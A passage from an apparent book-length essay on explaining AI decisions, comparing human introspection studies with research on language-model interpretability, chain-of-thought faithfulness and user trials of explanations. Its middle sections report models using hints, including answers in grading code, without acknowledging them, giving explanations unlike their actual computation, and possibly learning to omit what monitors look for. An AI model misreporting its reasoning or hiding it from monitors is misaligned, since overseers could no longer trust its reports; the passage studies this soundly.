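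Critics of the essay mostly doubt how much follows from it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads work on interpreting networks at Google DeepMind, told readers it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. He also worries that a neuron, such as one that recognises pointed objects, may do something quite unexpected when it fires together with another. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) relays a comment by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

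Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to and still not know how the network uses them. There are also many neurons to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to both Goodfire publications, measured how many neurons 23 public models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

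If Cammarata is right, the part of Burrell's mismatch that concerns meaning is much smaller than researchers believed, at least for the typical neuron, but the problem of scale remains. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted to look inside networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not work in those situations.

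### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used a method called the Jacobian lens to measure how much a pattern of activity affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. This spared them from labelling neurons one by one. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, so the method partly resembles gradient saliency, but it applies to activity inside the network instead of to the input. It picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) puts it. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations of these concepts the J-space.

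According to Anthropic, once "France" appears in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Similarly, someone who believes that a letter came from France can draw many different conclusions from that belief. A representation that the model can use in several ways is therefore a better candidate for something like a belief. The Dallas experiment tested only one use of "Texas".

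The J-space is also only a small part of the model's processing. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more complex abilities. An explanation based on the J-space could therefore be good for an answer that takes several steps but leave out nearly everything behind a quick classification.

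The company that built the model produced the findings, although outsiders had some influence on them. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that the report was still changing in response to their queries.

### What a label adds

Suppose researchers studied SmartCredit, the network that refused Lucie's mortgage, and found that the 13,483 in the middle was the activation of a neuron that fires for people who have moved house often. Suppose they also found that suppressing this neuron raised her score enough for the loan. Lucie would then have a far better answer than the bank gave her, because she could understand the cause and object if she had lived at one address all her life.

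But the researchers would choose the words. They could perhaps describe the same neuron as firing for young people, or for tenants, since both groups tend to move often. Lucie might accept one of these descriptions as a ground for refusal and be outraged by another. Further tests could help, such as trying the network on an elderly homeowner who moves every year. Where the characteristics nearly always occur together, as in the training data, there may be no fact about which one the neuron detects.

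It also matters whether a label describes what makes a neuron fire or what effect its firing has. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention John. An applicant wants to know what happened in her own case, and a label that fits a neuron's main role may not fit that case. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

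Even a correct label for an internal feature does not establish whether that feature is a good reason for the answer it causes. This is easy to overlook with Dallas, because Dallas is in Texas, so the internal step that caused the answer was also a good reason for it. After the researchers' swap, the California features caused "Sacramento" in much the same way, but California was a bad reason for an answer about Dallas. We can tell the two cases apart because we know some geography, not because we know the labels and causal connections. Similarly, a label for Lucie's neuron would not settle whether moving house should count against her.

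### New words for machine concepts

Some of what a network represents may have no human name. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed that people need new words for the concepts that machines use. For example, one of Cammarata's neurons responds to the feeling of vindication when a cheap purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. People understand this feeling well but have no single word for it. A word would make such a neuron easier to discuss, though a long description does nearly as well.

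Concepts that people don't yet have are harder to understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system, by solving positions on the board rather than through verbal explanations. Their performance improved, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind the system's moves, but it is difficult to tell how completely.

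The grandmasters learned without new words, so words may be less important than practice, at least at first. A new word also lacks the links to accepted ideas that Clancey looked for in an explanation, at least until people have used it for a while. With enough practice, a player could come to see one of AlphaZero's concepts as a reason for a move, because it helps win games and every player already wants to win. Loan officers could presumably learn to recognise an unfamiliar concept in a credit model in the same way, and might become good at predicting the model's scores. But a refused applicant could hardly dispute grounds that only trained loan officers can recognise.

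## Stated reasons checked against causes, in people and in language models

A refused applicant would not have to learn a network's concepts if the system could give its reasons in ordinary words. Language models can at least appear to do this. When asked why it gave an answer, a model replies in fluent sentences, much as a loan officer would. The reply explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning it correctly reports what produced the answer.

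Researchers can use the same kind of experiment to test whether people and language models report the actual causes of their answers. They change something that alters the answer, then check whether the stated reason mentions it. Psychologists were running such experiments decades before language models existed, and their results give reason not to assume that human explanations are faithful.

### Stockings and spilled coffee

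*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because they looked along the row and put off choosing until the end. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect.

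In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then named the first example they could think of in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

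Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they made a choice, they work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, without consulting any memory of how they decided. They would explain thinking of a detergent by saying it is a well-known brand rather than by mentioning the word "moon", because only the first seems like a plausible reason.

If this is right, people should be accurate about what influenced their judgments when the real cause is plausible, and outsiders should be equally accurate. Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and estimated how much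 each fact had influenced their judgments. Other women, the observers, never saw the file and guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments.

| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

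Readers correctly identified what had influenced their judgment of the applicant's intelligence, but so did people who had never made the judgment. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report isn't evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Each correlation between reported and actual influence is calculated from only five facts about the applicant, so the figures are rough.

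Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data also found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves acknowledged that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their predictions turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that people might deny the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

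*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment has little to do with introspection, because a pair's position is a cause of the decision process, not part of it. Suppose a shopper found the last pair silkier and chose it for that reason. Her belief caused her choice, so in Davidson's sense she reported her reason correctly, even though the belief was false. This seems a good defence of her honesty and, up to a point, her self-knowledge. But she still doesn't know why that pair felt silkier, and if the interviewer had rearranged the stockings, she might have praised a different pair.

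### Reasons for a choice someone did not make

The stockings experiment cannot show which shoppers were influenced by position, because some would have picked the right-most pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not have led to their choice. An experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

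Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned later raised the figure to at most 26%. When they missed a swap, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons can't have been about the original choice, such as preferring a woman for her dark hair after choosing a blonde. Other reasons must have come from the original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph now on the table looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident with or without one.

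Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness, and it occurs with more than faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but keep quiet. They showed 41 participants pairs of photographs, swapped the chosen picture on eight of 30 trials, and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but correctly identified 84% after learning about the manipulation. Ten people had never objected, yet they later picked out an average of 6.7 of their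 eight swaps. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Their pupils also tended to widen on swaps they had not objected to.

The results were less clear when Grassi and colleagues used faces. Their 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps but could identify only 43% afterwards, and they recognised 20 of the 68 they had not objected to. Some of this was poor memory, because they also forgot roughly half of the swaps they had reported. A Lund University thesis by Vogel found that people miss false feedback even when they know to look for it, so politeness can't fully explain the effect. It does seem to explain some of it, since *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports that people object more often when the experimenter seems unreliable.

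The participants who stayed quiet knew which picture they had chosen, which is reassuring about their self-knowledge. But eight of the ten said they had then made up reasons for the other picture because the situation seemed to call for it, so a listener would still have been misled.

### When people do know

Guided questioning can help people notice a swap. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces. On one swapped trial per person, they returned the photograph face down, and an interviewer helped the participant relive the moment of choosing, starting with what they had seen, heard and felt. After the interview, participants detected 80% of these swaps. However, the interview may mainly have strengthened their memory of the chosen face before they saw the wrong one, and people can remember which face they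 chose without knowing why.

The best evidence that people sometimes know their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers then fitted a formula to each person's choices. For people who considered every attribute, the formula gave each one a weight, much like the lender's formula. Others used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute, and the fitting allowed for those too.

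Participants also stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, though about half of these participants had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. For choices between films, the average was 0.57. The researchers described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of only 0.44.

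Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Observers saw all of one person's choices and earned money for working out that person's weights. The people who had made the choices did better, even though they were not paid for accuracy. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. They did less well at naming the combination of shortcuts they had used, with between 35% and 47% getting it right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

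These results contradict Nisbett and Wilson's claim that accurate reports come only from general theories about what influences people, but they don't contradict the stockings result. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The attributes on the screen were also all sensible reasons for renting a home, so nobody had to notice the influence of something they would never have considered a reason. Clancey's physicians had a different difficulty. They often couldn't justify rules they followed every day, possibly because they had never learned the justification.

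### Hints that change a model's answer

Language models often write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. A chain of thought looks like a ready-made explanation of the answer, so researchers wanted to know whether it is faithful.

Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) with a method much like the row of stockings. In one version, they began the prompt with several worked multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then chose (A) more often on the next question, even when it was wrong. Across 13 tasks, cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The chains of thought almost never mentioned the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*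 (2024) describes the models as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on newer models that had learned to reason at length. The researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user suggesting the answer and the answer appearing in data attached to the question or in code for marking the test.

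The study counted only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added to the question. It checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint, and adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

These percentages depend heavily on the experiment's design. The questions came from standard exams, and the hints gave the answer away, so a model could use one without writing anything about it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how such cues reach the model. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests openly available reasoning models, says that an earlier comparison found such models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but used only hints in which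 a user suggests the answer. The 25% figure is therefore not a fixed property of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or of language models in general.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary yes-or-no questions and looks for contradictions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it gives a different argument for each answer, at least one of those arguments probably did not determine the answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but they still did it sometimes.

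### Leaving out a cause and inventing one

A chain of thought can omit a hint that influenced the answer without saying anything false. The shopper who praised the silkiness of the last pair also left out a cause of the choice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues from this that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, since any readable summary of a huge calculation must leave things out.

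The argument is right that being incomplete and being unfaithful are different faults in an explanation, but how much an omission matters depends on what was left out. If a model chose (A) because the marking code listed it as the answer, a page of chemistry that never mentions the code would mislead anyone who asked why, even if every line were correct.

Chains of thought can be tested in a way that a shopper's explanation can't, because the text comes before the answer and researchers can edit it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or added mistakes, then let the model finish. If the answer changes, the text was helping to produce it. Often the answer stayed the same, which suggests that the model had reached it some other way. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026)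 compares this kind of test with one that changes the model's weights. Researchers train the model to forget the information in a step, rather than deleting the step from the text, and check whether it still gives the same answer.

A model that can answer without its chain of thought can write anything there, but this is harder when the task is too difficult to do without writing. Suppose a hint gives the correct option as the result of several steps of arithmetic. A model that can't do the arithmetic internally has to work through it in the visible text. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made the hints in Anthropic's design more complicated and found that models nearly always worked through a hint in writing when they couldn't use it otherwise.

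This helps with explanations of long calculations and plans, but less with explanations of a loan decision, which a large model could probably make without writing out any reasoning. Models may also learn to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for, so even if chains of thought are informative today, they may not remain so.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A stated reason can also describe steps that never took place. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, and they applied the same method to the sum 36 + 59. The model answered 95 without writing out any steps.

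The graph of the model's internal features showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by combining features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 to get a total around 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

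The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph contained nothing like it.

The reply correctly justifies the answer, because carrying the 1 does prove that it is 95, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but during training it had to find its own method of adding, which no textbook describes.

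This graph has the same limits as the one for Dallas. The finding also concerns a sum the model did without writing out any steps. If it had written out the column addition first, the written 1 could have been part of the calculation, and the same explanation might have been faithful.

An adult might also reach 95 without using the standard method, for example by adding 60 and subtracting 1, but they could usually tell you so. Morris and colleagues cite the steps of mental arithmetic as a standard example of what people can report. On this task, the model is more like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers than like a person doing arithmetic.

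### Whether models can detect their own states

The addition case leaves open whether models have any access to what happens inside them. Researchers have begun to test this by adding the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal activations, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge, and then asking the model whether it detects anything unusual. Because they chose the concept, they can check the model's answer.

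*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models can sometimes pass this test, and describes the ability as limited and functional. One of its experiments resembles the card trick with faces. The researcher writes an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply, then asks whether the model meant to say it. Normally the model calls it an accident. If the researcher also inserts the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model tends to accept the word as intended and may offer a reason for it. So its answer depends at least partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the visible text.

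*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran the basic test with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, a publicly available model. A second model judged whether each reply reported an injected thought and whether it named the correct concept. Even at the most favourable setting, with the concept injected at layer 37 of 62, the model detected 258 of the concepts less than 32% of the time.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted one of nine concepts early in a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model which concept it was. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information. The model's responses carried up to 1.66 bits, slightly more than is needed to narrow nine candidates to three. Rewording the prompt greatly improved the signal, which had been largely hidden.

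*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes four requirements for introspection from the earlier Anthropic work. A model's report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must stay inside the model, because a model could infer from its own writing about bridges that something was wrong, as any reader could. The report must also come from a representation of the state *as* a state, not just from a planted word carrying over into the output.

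The last requirement is the hardest to test. To test the second and third, the study alters the model's hidden activity at one position in a text, without changing the text itself, and asks the model which position, if any, was affected. The study identifies internal components that influence whether the model reports a change, and others that influence which position it names.

The requirement that the influence stay internal serves the same purpose as Nisbett and Wilson's observers, since both rule out reports that an outsider could have produced. Their experiments also show what a model could still fail to report even if it passed every time. The students who named Tide could recall the words "ocean" and "moon", but they couldn't report the effect of those words on their answer. Similarly, a model might detect that "recent move" is active inside it but not whether this caused it to refuse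 Lucie's mortgage.

### How far the likeness goes

Shoppers and language models tend to leave out causes that would make poor reasons, such as an item's position on a table or a run of questions whose correct answer was (A). They usually give the reasons their culture would expect instead. Nisbett and Wilson's account therefore seems to describe models too, and in one respect it fits them better than it fits people. A model's general theories about what causes a decision come from text, mostly written by people about people. Another model given only "36 + 59 = 95" could have produced the same explanation about carrying the 1.

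People learn explanations from each other too, but Morris and colleagues' participants knew something about their own choices that well-paid observers did not. Before a bank could treat a model's everyday explanations as better than an informed guess, researchers would need to show that those explanations, and not just reports of planted concepts, contain information about the model's decisions that outside observers lack.

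The other difference is what happens after someone gives a reason. A loan officer who says she refused one applicant because of two missed payments can expect questions if she approves another who also missed two. She has to point to a difference between them, change one of the decisions, or admit that the missed payments weren't her reason. So even a reason she made up on the spot may start to govern her decisions. Grassi and colleagues note that some choice-blindness studies report people's preferences shifting towards options they had been tricked into defending.

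A model's explanation normally has no such effect. The model may stay consistent with what it has written within one conversation, but its weights don't change, and it will assess the next applicant as if it had never explained the last refusal. The bank could record each stated reason, check later decisions against it, and reverse those that don't fit. Applicants could then hold the bank, though not the model, to the stated reasons.

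## Experiments on the explanations people ask for and use

A bank with a perfectly faithful account of its model would still have to decide how much to tell an applicant. Psychologists have long studied which explanations people give each other and which they accept. Miller reviewed this work because he thought explainable-AI researchers were relying mostly on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

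Miller highlights four findings. People want contrastive explanations, as the refused applicant did when she compared herself with her neighbour. They expect one or two causes, rarely the complete set. They find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than ones that cite probabilities. Explaining is social, so people adapt an explanation to what they think the listener already knows. In one of his examples, faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere both helped cause the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Anyone who asks why it exploded wants to hear about the seals, because oxygen is present at every launch.

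### How people settle on one cause

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version, Mr Jones has taken an unusual route home. In the other, he has taken his normal route but left a little early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change the route in the first version and the departure time in the second. When participants imagined being the truck driver's relatives instead, they more often changed something the truck driver had done.

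By one count, this short story contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people chose among them fairly predictably, looking for something abnormal and for something done by the person they were thinking about. An "if only" thought isn't quite an explanation, because a relative could wish that Mr Jones had gone home the usual way and still blame the driver.

In an experiment, Samland and Waldmann asked about causes more directly. In their story, only administrative assistants may take pens from a stationery cupboard. Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, and no pens are left. Participants rated the professor's action as a cause of the shortage more than three times as strongly as the assistant's. Shapley values would divide the responsibility equally, because the two did the same thing. People seem to hear a question about causes partly as a question about who broke a rule. An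 applicant who thinks a lender should not ask how long she has lived at her address might therefore name that factor as the cause of a refusal, even if it barely changed her score.

People also like one cause to account for several facts. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman called Cheryl who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising and had glandular fever and a stomach virus. This preference may have been reasonable, because if all four conditions are about equally common, having three at once is much less likely than having one.

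Tania Lombrozo tested this by telling some participants how common each illness was. Many people chose the single illness even when the combination of separate illnesses was more likely. This preference weakened when she gave them the combined probability, so they didn't have to work it out. People therefore use probabilities, but they favor simple explanations more than the probabilities justify.

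Probabilities work less well when they are the explanation itself. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her, because she wants to know what was wrong with her answers, or at least why everyone did badly. A lender gives the same kind of answer when it tells an applicant how often people with two missed payments default. The lender may have no other answer to give, since the weights in its formula come from associations of this kind.

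### Reasons for acts and causes for accidents

Miller thinks the psychologist Bertram Malle has given the most complete account of how people explain behaviour. According to Malle, people explain what someone did on purpose by that person's reasons, meaning what the person wanted and believed, and they explain what merely happened to someone, such as a fall, by causes. We can naturally ask for a woman's reasons for choosing a book, but asking for a man's "causes for falling over" sounds odd because the causes of a fall don't belong to the person who falls.

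People sometimes also explain intended acts by the background to a person's reasons, such as culture or personality, or by the skills and circumstances that allowed the person to succeed. Background explanations can make a person look less rational, since they leave out what the person was trying to do.

A loan refusal looks like an intended act, so an applicant who follows the usual pattern will ask for reasons. Explaining the model's weights would then give her a cause instead of a reason, as if a loan officer had explained his decision by describing his neurons. But it is unclear whether people apply this pattern to machines. The evidence Miller cites is a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. De Graaf and Malle argue that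 because people attribute human traits to artificial agents, they will expect the same kinds of explanation from them as from people.

The film shows how readily people use the vocabulary of reasons, but viewers can talk about what a triangle wants without believing that it wants anything. The shapes also moved and opened doors, unlike a credit score. We would learn more from an experiment that asked refused applicants what they wanted to know.

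The applicant may also be asking about the bank, not the model. O'Laughlin and Malle found that people explain a group's behavior differently depending on whether its members act together. Participants tended to explain why unrelated shoppers had come to a department store by mentioning background facts, such as a sale. If the shoppers were a group of friends, participants tended to say that they wanted to spend the day shopping together. If a bank counts as a group whose members act together, an applicant can reasonably want the bank's reasons without having an opinion on whether its software has reasons.

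### Feeling informed

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of how various things work, write a detailed explanation, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because people had found while trying to explain a mechanism that they knew less than they thought. This overestimate is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, add that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately.

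People are especially bad at judging how well they understand a mechanism, so asking users whether they understand a system is an unreliable way to test machine explanations. Loan applicants might report that they understand a lender's scoring system very well, yet be unable to say what would happen to their score if they missed another payment. It would be better to ask them to predict the effect of the missed payment.

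Trials of machine explanations have in fact measured at least four different outcomes, and each one needs its own design.

| Outcome | What participants do | What the trial needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation or the system | A second group that rates the same system with a different explanation or none |
| Prediction of the model | Work out what the model will do with new cases | Cases whose outputs participants haven't seen |
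| Better decisions | Decide cases that have a known right answer | A group with the same advice but no explanation, plus scores for people alone and the AI alone |
| Justified trust | Choose whether to follow each piece of advice | Both good and bad advice, with separate scores for each |

An explanation can improve people's decisions without justifying their trust in the AI. Suppose people get 70% of cases right by themselves, and an AI gets 90% right. Any explanation that makes people defer to the AI more often will probably raise their score, even if the explanation is nonsense. If the AI also gets 70% right, deferring every time won't raise their score, and they will improve only if they can tell which advice to reject.

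### What the early trials found

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the human alone and the human-AI team. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets, and compared people who received only its recommendations with people who also received explanations. The human-AI teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve the teams' accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

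In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether it helps to show people the model itself, in experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. The models all behaved identically, but some used few input features and others used many. Some participants could see how the model worked and others could not, as if our lender had shown some staff the formula and the rest only the score.

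Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Participants who could see how the model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

This complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models but doesn't refute it. An auditor can study a simple formula at leisure before anyone uses it, whereas these participants had to make sense of the model while making decisions. A lender could use a readable formula without displaying it with every application.

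Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent such problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two tools, the SHAP software and one that builds models that add up a separate curve for each feature. According to a summary by Jude (2020) with the same title, the data scientists tended to over-trust both tools. Watching people use a tool is a good way to find out how they misread it, but it can't show whether they would have done better without it.

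Explanations can also leave out too much. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Participants understood the recommender best when the explanation was both correct and complete, although this took more effort. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for clarification more often when given one.

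This seems to conflict with the finding that people want only one or two causes, but people may have had different goals. One cause can be enough for someone who wants to know why a particular song came up, but not for someone who wants to predict what the system will recommend next.

### Explaining the likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried to make explanations more useful by comparing the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62, exercises little, likes indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

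The AI recommends pilates for Natalie. An ordinary explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call unilateral, lists everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and group classes. The contrastive explanation starts from the fact that many people would choose resistance training for her. According to this explanation, resistance training may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

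The researchers gave each exercise a score with a weighted sum much like the lender's formula. They fitted one set of weights to the choices of an exercise expert and another to the choices of ordinary people, and used the second set to predict the likely mistake. For each aspect of the task, such as flexibility, they then calculated

difference = expert's weight × (how well pilates fits Natalie − how well resistance training fits her)

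Aspects with positive differences favour pilates, and those with negative ones are points to concede. The language model GPT-4 turned both kinds of points into fluent prose and added background facts, such as how pilates improves flexibility.

Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone to test whether they had improved at the task. The researchers analysed results from 628 people and adjusted the final scores for how well people had done at the start.

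| Help received | Correct on the final five questions |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

Contrasting the AI's choice with the predicted mistake improved scores by 8 percentage points over the unilateral explanation, or about 0.4 of a question out of five. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), compared with 0.65 over the group with no help. However, the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had AI help, which may have widened that second difference.

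It is less certain that the improvement came from predicting the mistake. The predicted mistake did better than a random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Some of the benefit may have come from having any comparison. The final questions came straight after the practice, so we don't know how long the improvement lasted.

The explanations did not improve decisions while the AI was available. People who saw the predicted mistake got 56% right with the AI's help, and people with unilateral explanations got 58%. The AI was right 71% of the time, so both groups would have done better by always following it. Both groups also followed its wrong advice 58% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the alternative in the contrastive explanation was an even worse choice, so the comparison did not help people find the right answer.

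How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Those who scored higher on feeling connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, made more accurate decisions but also followed more bad advice. Both would happen if feeling connected made people follow the AI more often.

People also learned from explanations that did not always report the causes of the AI's choice. When the AI was right, the expert's weights determined both its suggestion and the points in its favour. But the researchers had planned the AI's mistakes, and GPT-4 wrote arguments for the mistaken suggestions too. Participants received reasons for choosing an exercise and could learn about exercise from them, just as a student could learn medicine from the effect of tetracycline on teeth without learning how MYCIN worked.

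That seems fine for teaching but risky for advice, because a language model can write a persuasive case for a wrong answer. One possible remedy is to have it argue both sides. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a language model presented evidence for and against a claim, which reduced people's reliance on its wrong answers.

### Letting people choose what counts

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used human judgment to shorten explanations. A classifier helped participants decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. The attribution method LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier.

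In the first study, with 118 people, two groups first went through ten reviews. One group listed the words they thought mattered, and the other marked whether each word LIME highlighted should count. A small model used these answers to predict which words each person would consider relevant in new reviews, and the display greyed out the other highlights. A third group saw LIME's highlights unchanged.

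Both groups given selective explanations found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but their decisions did not improve significantly. All participants judged the same 20 reviews, and most of the errors were on two of them, so the study was not a very good test of accuracy.

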